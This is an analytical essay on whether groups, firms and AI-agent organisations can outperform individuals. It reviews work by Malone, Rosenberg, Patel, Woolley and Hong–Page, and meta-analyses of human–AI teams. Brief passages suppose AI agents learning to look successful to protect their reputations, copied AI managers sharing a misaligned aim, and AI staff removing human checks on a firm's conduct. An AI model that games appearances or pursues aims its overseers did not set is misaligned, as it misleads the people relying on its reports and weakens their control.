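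A company of AI agents would also not be limited by fixed algorithms. It could retrain its workers or replace them all with a better model, which no employer can do with human brains. It might also share information among them faster than speech allows, and it could copy its best worker. Better members raise the mean in the model above, so even a small group could produce ideas that no human would have. This doesn't establish how far the improvement would continue, because Benthall's argument about the need for outside data also applies to AI workers.

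Difficulty in choosing well is harder to blame on human beings, because teams of language models have it too. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of combining answers from language models on 42 tasks. With majority voting, a team of different models had an estimated win rate of 49.6 per cent, no better than a team of copies of one model. Using different models helped only when a good judge picked the best answer. Judging was itself difficult, and individual judges often disagreed about the ranking. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, like employees who all had the same training.

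AI groups can do better than their best member when they choose well among their members. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AI chess players with different styles, based on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The best player was 30 rating points stronger than AlphaZero, and the team was 50 points stronger than AlphaZero when it used a planning method to choose among its players. A 50-point advantage means scoring about 57 per cent against AlphaZero, so this is strong synergy, though the gain is modest.

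Some tasks avoid the problem because a computer can score each answer. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) uses such tasks. Several teams of AI agents work separately, and the highest-scoring answer is chosen. In an example with five runs, the expected best score rises from 5.4 for one run to 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. Corporate strategy can't be scored this way, so a company of AI agents would still have to decide which plan to trust.

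Only some of the causes of bad strategy are human. One is that managers protect their reputations, though AI agents could develop similar habits if their training rewarded them for looking successful. Investors who can see a mistake but cannot profit from correcting it would be in the same position whoever ran the company. Replacing the staff with AI would also remove people who might refuse an order or fear prison, so the company could lose a check on its conduct as well as its human limitations.

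A commenter on AISafety.info's article addresses the remaining question, that of depth. The commenter distinguishes many minds working side by side from minds that somebody has organised, and sees no reason why clever enough organisation could not make ordinary minds imitate a greater one. With human members this would be very slow, because each step of the imitated thought would need people to read, talk or write. AI agents could exchange the same messages far faster, so they may offer the first practical way to test whether organisation can make up for the lack of an Einstein.

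## Two views of what AI adds: stronger human groups, or organisations without people

People who expect AI to make organisations far more capable disagree about who will work in them. Some think that people and AI systems together will outperform either alone, because each has skills the other lacks. Others expect firms with no human workers to outcompete those that have them, even if no single AI worker is cleverer than a talented person. The two forecasts partly concern different periods, since advocates of mixed groups usually assume AI with large gaps in its abilities, while those who expect AI-only firms assume AI that can do almost anything a person can.

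### Superminds

Thomas Malone, who directs the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, uses the word "supermind" for a group of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. Companies, governments and the editors of Wikipedia all qualify, so a supermind can be far less capable than Bostrom's collective superintelligence. In his book *Superminds* (2018), Malone writes that people and computers, connected in the right ways, can often do better than either could alone.

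His best argument for this is that human groups have done almost everything our species has achieved, as he told Asian Management Insights in *Superminds at Work*. It therefore makes more sense to add computers to those groups than to build a machine and then look for a place for a human supervisor. Computers can do what they are better at, such as arithmetic and some kinds of pattern recognition, and people can do the rest. Computers also connect people on a scale that was impossible when information travelled on paper, so even a fairly stupid computer can make a group cleverer.

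Malone sorts superminds into five types by how they make decisions. In a hierarchy, the group delegates decisions to particular members. Google's algorithms, for example, make all the operational decisions needed to answer a search, while people train and maintain them. In a democracy, members vote, and software allows a "liquid" version in which voters decide some issues themselves and delegate the rest to a trusted person or a program. A market's decision is the sum of many agreements between buyers and sellers, and some of the traders have long been programs. Communities decide by informal consensus and shared norms, as on Wikipedia, where people and bots edit the same articles. In an ecosystem, whoever has the most power prevails, as when countries are at war or companies and governments compete for influence.

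Several forms usually operate at once, and they can interfere with each other. An online discussion group is a community, but the algorithm that chooses what its members see often serves a market for advertising. Malone accepts that computers can make a group more stupid, as when fake news misleads voters.

According to Downes's summary of Malone's book, machines supply specialised intelligence and people supply general intelligence. That division of labour has aged, because general-purpose AI models now write, program and do research, which leaves people a smaller share of the work than in 2018. But Malone also expects people to keep setting goals and judging results by human values, however much computers can do. That depends on what people want, and a firm's owners might prefer to leave even those decisions to AI.

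Malone's categories describe whole organisations. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, describe the interactions within a group of people and AI agents as a network with three layers. The information layer contains the messages they exchange, and the physical layer contains their physical contact, such as a robot working beside someone in a factory. The cognition layer contains mental processes that can't be observed directly, like remembering and making sense of a situation. Changes in one layer can cause changes in another. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system examine the same scan. The system's message about what it found changes where she looks, and if she trusts the system too much, she may miss a tumour she would have found alone.

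This framework lets researchers apply what they know about human networks to mixed groups. Some studies of human teams find that performance rises with the number of connections between members up to a point and then falls. Performance follows the same pattern as differences in thinking style grow, because people who think very differently struggle to understand each other. AI could move these limits, depending on its role. As a translator it might make a diverse team easier to run, and as a coach it could guide members who each see only part of the situation. But the framework does not predict which arrangement will work best. Cui and Yasseri say the right size, structure and ratio of people to AI need more study.

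They do give an example of the benefit they expect, a system that combined human judgement with AI models and detected deepfake videos better than either did alone. They also give a less encouraging example from finance, where trading programs generally make markets more efficient but sometimes follow one another into a crash too fast for people to intervene.

### Linking many small conversations

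Large groups struggle to hold a conversation, however clever their members are. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) puts the ideal size for a conversation at four to seven people. With 10 or 12 it turns into a series of monologues, and above 15 or 20 it becomes a presentation. In an hour, five people can speak for 12 minutes each, but 240 people would have 15 seconds each. Polls and prediction markets can collect opinions from thousands of people, but they give them little chance to change each other's minds.

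Louis Rosenberg proposes dividing a large group into subgroups of about five, which all discuss the same question at once. An AI agent in each subgroup sends the main points of the discussion to the agents in other subgroups, which put them to their own members as ordinary remarks. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a matching program tracks the arguments each subgroup has heard and sends it new ones chosen to challenge its prevailing view. Meanwhile, a language model estimates from each person's messages which answer they favour and how strongly, and the system combines these estimates into an answer for the whole group.

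The linking agents add no information of their own, though Rosenberg would give each subgroup a second agent that supplies facts. His design guards against the hasty agreement that Hutchins saw in simulations. With 14 subgroups, discussion begins as 14 separate conversations, and a forceful speaker can dominate only one. However, an argument can reach another subgroup only if a language model selects it to pass on. If all the agents run on the same model, they may all drop the same kinds of argument.

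Rosenberg wants such groups to outperform every one of their members, human or AI. He calls this collective superintelligence, though Bostrom's standard for the term is much higher. He also has a moral reason for keeping people in the conversation, because he expects that once AI systems seem to know more than their human colleagues, managers will defer to the AI even on decisions that call for human values.

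Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, sells this technology as Thinkscape. The company's *Thinkscape Pricing* lists 45-minute sessions for up to 400 people. Company staff also wrote most of the research on how well Thinkscape works, so the details of the tests matter.

*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups of about 35 paid participants took a standard intelligence test, choosing the missing piece of a visual pattern from eight options. The software divided each group into seven subgroups of five, who had four minutes per question to discuss the answer by text. The groups averaged 80.5 per cent correct, while another 35 people who took the test alone averaged 45.7 per cent. The researchers then used the solo answers to simulate subgroups that voted without talking, which scored 64.1 per cent. The groups that talked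 reached an IQ of 128, compared with 115 for the simulated votes, which is about where the majority votes in *Crowd IQ* levelled off.

Talking evidently helped much more than voting. The effect of the AI agents is less clear, because no groups talked without them. Five people in an ordinary chat room might have explained the patterns to each other just as well. The group members also didn't take the test alone, so we can't tell whether any group beat its own best member. None of the 35 people who worked alone matched the groups' average. But if scores follow a normal curve with that sample's average and spread, the best of 35 people should get about 85 per cent, slightly better than the groups did.

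In the 2026 paper's basketball test, groups of 25 to 30 fans predicted which team would do better than the bookmakers' points spread implied. They were right in 31 of 50 games, or 62 per cent, while individuals averaged 52 per cent. However, someone tossing a coin would do at least as well as the groups about 6 per cent of the time, and seven of the 43 regular participants did so on their own. In the largest test, reported in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar. Their joint answer was 12 per cent out, against 25 per cent for the average of their separate answers, but with only one jar this could easily have been luck. The technology looks like a promising way to hold a large meeting, but there is little sign yet that groups using it outperform all their members.

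### A firm made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposite forecast in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a firm in which AI does all the work, including management, and each AI worker can do almost anything a human can. He thinks most people focus too much on how clever each model will be and overlook what a firm could do simply because its workers are digital. He is 25 per cent confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. AI-only firms could still outcompete firms that employ people even if several of his details are wrong.

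Copying is the simplest of his mechanisms. A company that wants another engineer as good as its best one has to find such a person, hire them and wait while they learn the job. An AI firm could copy the engineer, including the judgement and unwritten know-how that take longest to acquire. It would also pay for the training only once. If training costs *F*, each copy costs *c* to run and the firm uses *n* copies, then

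cost per worker = *F*/*n* + *c*

Suppose a firm spends $10 million training an AI engineer in a narrow speciality. The training costs $1 million per copy if the firm makes ten copies, and $1,000 per copy if it makes 10,000. The firm could therefore afford to give its AI workers far more expertise than any employer could give a person, because a person's training benefits only one worker.

Much of a good team's ability lies in how its members work together, and Patel thinks an AI firm could copy that too. It could take a team as effective as the early staff of SpaceX and set copies of it to work on a thousand projects at once. He takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry. Branwen's answer was that companies are made of people, so they cannot reproduce their culture reliably and often lose it as they age. Fast-food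 chains come closest, but only by reducing the work to procedures that new staff can learn quickly. If an AI firm could copy its whole culture, it could copy its best departments with small variations, then do the same with the best of those copies. This is the most persuasive part of the essay, because human firms have long tried to copy their culture and mostly failed.

Copies that do different jobs would learn different things. People need years to pass on what they know, but Patel expects a central model to absorb what all its copies learn and then send out new copies with that knowledge. The copies might share what they learn by writing summaries or by exchanging their internal representations directly. Engineers might also edit the central model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

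Patel calls this central model "mega-Sundar", after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who learns about his company mainly from filtered reports. If each of some 200,000 employees wrote 5,000 words a day, they would produce a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through 120,000. An AI manager could read the full billion if the firm bought enough computing power, and copies of it could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. Every decision would then follow from a single strategy. The AI manager could also test thousands of plans in simulation before choosing one, and Patel thinks $100 billion a year might be a reasonable price for it.

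He also expects the copies to share the firm's goals, so managers would no longer need to worry about employees who pursue their own interests. This is true only if the original shares those goals. If it has a different aim, all 30,000 middle managers copied from it will have that aim too.

Patel expects AI to make firms much larger, citing Coase. But AI would also make it cheaper to find suppliers and negotiate contracts, so firms would grow only if their internal costs fell by more than the costs of using the market. Patel does not conclude that one firm would take over the economy, because any planner needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide, and a very large firm might no longer be guided by it.

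One reader objected that workers are also customers, so firms that replace them destroy the demand for their own products. This could be a serious problem for the economy as a whole, but it would hardly protect firms that employ people, since they would lose the same customers and still have higher costs.

### Whether people still add something

If Malone and Rosenberg are right, a mixed group has to do better than either people or AI alone. Tests often leave out the comparison with AI alone. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) added a fact-finding AI agent to small teams, whose accuracy in picking baseball winners rose from 60.0 to 76.4 per cent, but no AI system made the same forecasts without a team. Malone's MIT Center for Collective Intelligence reports that combinations of people and AI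 often make worse decisions than the better of the two would alone, though they show promise in creative work. The members of a group evidently need to know whose judgement to trust on each point, as well as having different skills.

People could remain useful even if AI became better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him, because her time is scarce. This argument is weaker for AI, because a firm that needs more of an AI worker's time can run another copy for the price of the computing. People would then be worth including mainly for what a more capable AI would still lack, such as the legal authority to sign something or knowledge that nobody has recorded. Researchers could track whether people still add anything by giving the same tasks to people, to AI and to both together each time a better model appears. If the mixed groups' lead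 over AI alone shrank to nothing on most tasks, the case for mixed groups would have to rest on values instead of performance.

### Whether copies share the same blind spots

Suppose that each reviewer misses a tenth of the errors in a piece of work. If five reviewers miss errors independently, all five will miss a given error only once in 100,000 times. If they share the same blind spots, they will all miss it one time in ten, and the other four reviewers add nothing to the first. Copies of one AI model might fall between these cases. If half of the errors that one copy misses are invisible to every copy, adding more copies can't reduce the share of missed errors below 5 per cent.

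Patel argues that larger populations have historically produced new ideas faster, and that an AI firm could have millions of workers. But a million workers who think alike may have few ideas. Petter Holme (2026) makes a broader objection in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a reply to Evans and colleagues. He points out that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and takes diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that adding more minds does not help indefinitely. He suspects that collective stupidity and intelligence may already balance out, but admits that nobody knows, and would prefer to stop arguing from analogies with human society. Dropping those analogies would remove much of Patel's case for large AI populations and some of Malone's case for mixed groups.

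Cui and Yasseri ask whether several agents that run on one model should count as separate members of a group. They think AI lacks the deeper kind of diversity, which in people comes from personality, values and experience. But copies need not stay identical. One that spends a year designing batteries will have seen different evidence from one that spends it selling cars, and Patel expects most copies to specialise. Specialisation conflicts with another of his mechanisms, merging what the copies have learned, because the more thoroughly they merge it, the more alike they become.

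This is fairly easy to measure. Researchers could give copies of one model different experience, set them all the same problems and count how often they fail on the same ones. They would need to test human colleagues on the same problems for comparison.

### How much coordination copying removes

Copying an AI saves some of the effort of coordination, because each copy already knows how the others think and needs little background explained. If each copy passed on 99 per cent of what matters, 94 per cent of a message would survive six steps through a hierarchy, compared with about half if people passed on 90 per cent. Patel goes further and expects almost no miscommunication.

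But coordination also includes deciding who does what, which identical workers still have to do. Two copies can change the same part of a design without knowing about each other's work, and the parts then won't fit together, as happened with the A380's wiring. Amdahl's law applies to copies too, since some steps have to wait for others.

Even the central manager may have to rely on summaries. A billion words a day is probably too much for one copy to consider together, so thousands of copies would have to share the reading and summarise it for each other, and every summary leaves something out. In a footnote, Patel suggests that firms might want their AI workers to communicate in short messages, because compressing what they know makes them work out what is important. In that case the AI chief executive would still be reading filtered reports, though much better ones than Pichai gets.

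Tests of multi-agent systems can show how far Patel is right that copying changes the economics of large organisations. The most useful tests would give a large task to ten copies of an AI, then a hundred, then a thousand, and record how much each copy produces and how much of its effort goes into dealing with the others. If output per copy held steady or rose as copies were added, Patel's claim would hold. If it fell about as fast as it does in human firms, an AI firm would have cheaper and better workers but would find it about as hard to grow.

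## Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

Muehlhauser thought it would be strange if an organisation that was good at digging oil wells was also good at writing novels. Since 2010, psychologists have tested a similar idea on small groups by giving them a series of quite different tasks and checking whether the groups that do well at one tend to do well at the rest. Some believe that groups have a general intelligence of their own, which they call *c*. Others think the scores mainly reflect how clever the members are, or how hard they try.

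### How a general factor is found

The method comes from research on individuals. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists measure this tendency as a correlation, which is 0 if two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. They use factor analysis to find the first factor, which is the weighted total of all the test scores that accounts for the most variance, or spread, in people's results. In intelligence tests the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance, and psychologists call it general intelligence, or *g*.

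If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, then

share of variance = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With five tests and a correlation of 0.28, the first factor accounts for about 42 per cent of the variance. It would account for 20 per cent even if the tests had nothing in common, and somewhat more in a small sample, where some scores line up by chance. The 42 per cent should therefore be compared with a figure above 20, not with zero.

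The calculation also doesn't show why the scores are correlated. Anything that raises or lowers all the scores together, such as intelligence or how well people slept, will produce a general factor.

### The evidence for *c*

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, applied this method to 699 people in groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the groups' scores, and the second for 18 per cent. The formula predicts a similar figure for the first factor from the scores' average correlation of 0.28. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The groups' *c* scores correlated at 0.52 with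 their draughts results. The members' average IQ correlated at 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance.

The second study used 152 groups, and the first factor explained 44 per cent of the variance in their scores. The final task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, IQ correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, the members' average IQ again did not significantly predict performance, but *c* did.

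Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average IQ (0.15) and with the cleverest member's IQ (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at judging emotions from pictures of people's eyes (0.26). Groups with more women also scored higher (0.23), largely because the women did better on the eyes test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. The significant effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.26 means that the eyes test accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences between groups.

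Woolley's team later repeated the experiment with groups that communicated only by text. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that the first factor explained 41 per cent of the variance in scores for these groups and 49 per cent for groups that met face to face. The eyes test predicted *c* equally well in both, which is odd if it measures how well people read faces, because members of the online groups couldn't see each other. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, point out that the test partly measures vocabulary. It may therefore partly measure ordinary intelligence, which *c* is supposed to be distinct from.

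The largest body of evidence is in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combines 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again finds strong support for a general factor, and *c* predicted performance on tasks outside the test. The best predictor of *c* was how well members worked together, followed by individual skill and then group make-up. Individual skill has a clearer role here than in the 2010 study. If *c* holds up, researchers who add AI to human teams could try to raise a single score.

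### What the scores might reflect instead

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor, *c*, explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. The same problem appears in the first study of the 2010 paper, where *c* accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the visual puzzles and 64 per cent in typing, but only 18 per cent in moral reasoning and 14 per cent in brainstorming. All these percentages are inflated, because each task is part of the total it is compared with.

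They also suspected that two features of the data had inflated the correlations. First, some groups may hardly have tried. If one group in ten gives up and scores two standard deviations below the others on every task, otherwise unrelated tasks will have a correlation of 0.26, about what Woolley's team found. Second, group scores are built from the work of individuals. If clever people tend to do well on every task, groups with more of them will too, even if the groups have no ability of their own.

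Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data supported neither suspicion, and that the critics had misinterpreted the weak links with some tasks. They agreed that the measures needed improvement. My example of groups that give up is only a possibility. Such groups really would do worse at everything, but we would not usually call their problem a lack of intelligence.

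Luke Rowe and two colleagues reviewed 19 samples in 2021, of which only seven were independent of Woolley's team. Every attempt to reproduce *c* by her team or its associates succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The review found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on outside tasks (reported in Rowe, Hattie and Munro, *High-performing teams*, 2024). At that level, if two groups were picked at random, the one with the higher *c* would do better on such a task about 58 times in 100. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance, but that figure comes from just five samples, and older meta-analyses of team performance had put that correlation at about 0.28. About four in five of the samples in the review were too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

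Rowe and colleagues then ran their own test, with 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors fitted the scores better than one. The first covered reasoning, memory and brainstorming, and the second covered vocabulary. Psychologists have long divided individual intelligence in a similar way, into the ability to solve new problems and the knowledge a person has acquired. However, even the two-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, and 29 groups is a small sample for choosing between models.

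None of Woolley's three predictors was statistically significant in this experiment. The eyes test's correlation with the groups' total score was 0.27, practically the same as in 2010, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Contrary to the 2010 findings, groups with more women did slightly worse, and groups with less equal conversation did slightly better.

The groups' scores also did not predict how well they ranked equipment for surviving on the moon. The scores did predict the marks that 30 of the students received for group assignments at university, with a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for individual IQ. The students had presumably done those assignments with different people. If so, a score meant to measure one group predicted how its members did in other groups, which suggests that it partly measures the members themselves.

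Blanchard and colleagues found a much closer link with individual ability. They tested 105 pairs of people on problems with a single correct answer, and the pairs' collective intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the members' individual intelligence. Social sensitivity still helped, but equal turn-taking did not, and pairs of women scored lower than pairs of men. The close link may be partly due to the study's design, since one of the three tests for pairs was a matched version of the individual intelligence test, and two people have less to coordinate than five.

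The choice of tasks probably explains some of the disagreement. A group can solve a visual puzzle if one member sees the answer and convinces the others, so individual ability should matter a lot. It should matter less in planning a joint shopping trip, where people must divide the work and compromise. Blanchard and colleagues cite a comparison of earlier experiments in which a single factor appeared only for well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to a right answer. Groups seemed to have several separate abilities on tasks that called for planning, creativity or settling conflicts, which are closer to managers' daily work.

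Woolley's side has also moved partly away from a single score. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) conclude that collective intelligence emerges from collective memory, attention and reasoning. Their hierarchical model places a general factor above these three components and fits best in groups that have had time to learn how to work together. But the paper draws on the same total of 22 studies and 1,356 groups as the 2021 paper, so it reinterprets existing evidence and is not an independent replication.

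Both sides can accept that groups' scores on different tasks usually correlate positively, at a little under 0.3 on average. They disagree about whether this reflects one ability or several, and about how much of it would remain after properly accounting for the members' own intelligence. Researchers with no stake in the result could settle the second disagreement fairly cheaply by testing several hundred groups, measuring individuals and groups on the same kinds of problem, and then moving people between groups. If *c* is a property of the group, a good group's score should change when equally clever strangers replace its members.

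### From small groups to firms

Even if the *c* factor were well established, it would fall far short of showing that firms are superintelligent. The groups in these experiments had two to six members, many of them strangers, who typically worked together for an hour or two. They had no managers, no archive of past work and no budget for hiring specialists, which was Benthall's answer to the problem of breadth. The members of such a small group can also all talk to each other, unlike the staff of a large firm.

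A general factor describes how groups differ from one another, not how well they perform. If every group in Woolley's studies had scored 20 points higher on each task, the correlations and the factor would have been the same. A *c* factor could therefore exist among groups that all did worse than their best member, and every firm could outperform every individual even if no *c* factor existed among firms. The experiments are relevant to Muehlhauser's concern about whether ability in one field carries over to others, but not to Bostrom's requirement that a collective superintelligence vastly outperform existing systems.

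### Whether diversity beats ability

A group could outperform its best members if the others noticed things the best ones missed. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), by Lu Hong and Scott Page, presented a simulation and a theorem that seemed to establish a stronger claim, that a team chosen at random from a diverse pool of problem solvers could beat a team of the pool's best individuals. *The Logic of Diversity* suggests imagining the members taking turns, each starting where the last one got stuck.

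Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. An able solver who starts from the first or second solution reaches the fourth, but one who starts from the third gets stuck there. A weaker solver can only move from the third to the fourth. Averaged over the four starting points, the able solver scores 3.75 and the weaker one 2.75. Two copies of the able solver still score 3.75, because both get stuck at the third solution, but a pair with one solver of each kind always reaches the fourth and scores 4.

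The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that no solver working alone always finds the best solution, that wherever one gets stuck another can make progress, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. Extra copies of a solver add nothing. A large enough group of solvers drawn at random, copies included, will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger draw.

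The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this is true for an uninteresting reason. She explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, which by assumption always finds the best solution. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the best 50 results are kept, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The "diverse" team wins because it includes the best solver and all the others, while the "able" team is one solver repeated. The example amounts to choosing 50 people from six applicants, which no employer does.

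She also found a mistake in the theorem as published. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back, so the team never makes progress. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she thinks the repaired version does little more than restate its assumptions. Page wrote in a 2007 book that the theorem was as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. The repaired version may well be that certain, but it does not support his advice that employers choosing among clever applicants should "seek out difference".

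The simulation is more interesting because the members of the able team differed from one another. Hong and Page placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value. A solver was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which allows 6,840 solvers. Each solver checked the points at those distances ahead, in order, and moved whenever it found a higher value. Ten randomly chosen solvers working together beat the ten best, and Thompson got the same result when she repeated the simulation.

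She attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms, and not to diversity. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing the lists position by position. Teams she built to have the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than a typical random team. But the measure is poor because it counts the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they use the same steps. The teams she listed from one run support Hong and Page's intuition better than their measure does. The ten best solvers were alike and tended to look in the same places. Between them they used only ten of the 20 step lengths, and three of them had the same steps in different orders. The ten random solvers used 19 step lengths.

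This result may not carry over to people. The values on the circle are random, so a high value at one point gives no clue about the next, and nobody can have expertise that would help on another problem. In later simulations where neighbouring points had similar values, teams of top performers did better than diverse teams. Diverse teams did well again when the pool of possible methods was larger. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeats Hong and Page's work and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) proves a theorem in the same style in which ability beats diversity, and criticises the use of Hong and Page's theorem in arguments for democracy.

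Page makes a broader argument in *Making the Difference* that does not depend on the theorem: problem-solving tools can be worth more in combination than separately, as with the weaker solver in the example above. That is plausible, and Krush's exchanges with stronger players during the game against Kasparov may be an instance. It justifies hiring someone who can get further where the present staff are stuck, which is a kind of ability. The assumption that copies add nothing is harder to apply to people than to algorithms. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten human painters are unlikely to do.

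### How a group can contradict itself

An intelligent system also needs consistent beliefs, and a group's beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to launch a product, and have agreed to do so only if it is safe (P) and customers will buy it (Q).

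| | P: it is safe | Q: customers will buy it | P and Q: launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the board believes, by two votes to one on each question, that the product is safe, that customers will buy it, and that these two claims are not both true.

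If each director answered the first two questions by tossing a coin, the contradiction would arise about 9 per cent of the time, rising to nearly 25 per cent in a very large group. Real directors share evidence and talk to each other, which could make the contradiction more or less common.

A different way of counting votes doesn't help. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet four conditions together: accepting any consistent set of views from the members, giving every member equal weight, settling each question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always producing complete and consistent answers. On the board, two directors accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Since each statement has two votes, a rule that treats all questions alike must give all three the same verdict. If two votes are enough, the board accepts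 all three and contradicts itself. If two votes are not enough, it rejects all three, and so holds that P and Q are each false but also that both are true.

A group that wants consistent judgements therefore has to give something up. The board could vote only on P and Q and derive the decision from them, but it would then launch a product that two of its three directors oppose launching. It could vote only on the launch and leave its reasons unsettled, which makes its next decision harder to predict. It could let the chair decide, so that the directors no longer count equally. Or it could require more than two-thirds of the votes for any statement. Three statements that together are inconsistent could not all pass under that rule, because at least one director would have to accept all three, and no consistent director could. But this board would then reach no position on P, Q or the launch.

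Under the first method, the board's decision differs from what most of its members think. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard some groups as agents in their own right, because nobody can work out the group's view on a question by counting the members' views. This supports Kuipers's claim that a corporation's decisions are more than those of its leaders, but it only weakly supports calling the corporation intelligent, since three directors could follow the procedure faithfully and be wrong about both safety and sales.

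A firm faces a harder problem than a board with three questions, because its departments settle related questions months apart. If earlier decisions bind later ones, their order affects the outcome. A board that first votes that a product is safe and then votes against launching it must conclude that customers won't buy it, although two of its three directors think they will. To avoid this, the firm needs a record of its decisions and somebody with the authority to reopen them.

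## What happens when AI joins human teams and firms

On average, people do better work with AI than without it, but a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two would alone. In company teams, AI can contribute much of what a human colleague would, but it can also hinder the team. Executives describe tiny teams whose output has multiplied, but those gains have not spread to the companies around them.

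### Beating the person or beating the AI

Whether AI has improved a group's work depends on the comparison. Let *H* be the average score of people working alone, *A* the AI's score alone and *C* their score together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gain, which in these symbols are

human augmentation = *C* − *H*

human–AI synergy = *C* − (the higher of *H* and *A*)

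Suppose doctors have to decide whether each of 100 patients has a certain disease. Doctors alone diagnose 70 patients correctly, an AI system alone diagnoses 90, and doctors using the system diagnose 85. The system helps the doctors get 15 more diagnoses right, but the hospital would make five fewer mistakes if it let the system decide alone. Malone's case for mixed groups depends on synergy, where the combination does better than either people or AI alone, so showing augmentation is not enough to support it.

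Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

A similar 2024 review by the same team covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. That older shortfall falls within the newer one's margin of error, 0.18 to 0.52, so combining people and AI has not clearly become less effective, but the shortfall remains with generative AI.

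The evidence on synergy is much thinner than the evidence on augmentation, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. The method also slightly favours people or AI working alone, since the combination is compared with whichever happened to score higher. If people and AI were equally good, and each average came from 50 independent trials, luck would produce a shortfall of about 0.08, which is too little to explain the shortfall of 0.35. But results varied enormously between experiments, so some combinations may well achieve synergy.

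AI agents did most of the work on the 2026 review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review is slow, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now well out of date.

A person can worsen a good AI's results by overruling it in the wrong cases. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. Suppose the AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor overrules it on 15, of which it got five wrong. She corrects five diagnoses and spoils ten, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from 90 to 85. To do better, she would have to know where the AI fails, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

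*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that, in the 2024 review, human-AI teams did better when the people were initially better than the AI, and that people often reduced the AI's performance when it was the stronger of the two. If that pattern holds, better models will make synergy harder, at least on decisions with a right answer. People and AI may also make the same mistakes, because both have learned from the same literature.

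People can learn when to trust a system, but few experiments have given them the chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in the earlier review and found that most had neglected ways of helping people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that gave this feedback. Companies may find it difficult to do the same, because feedback on important decisions is often slow or missing, as when a firm rejects a product and never finds out whether it would have sold.

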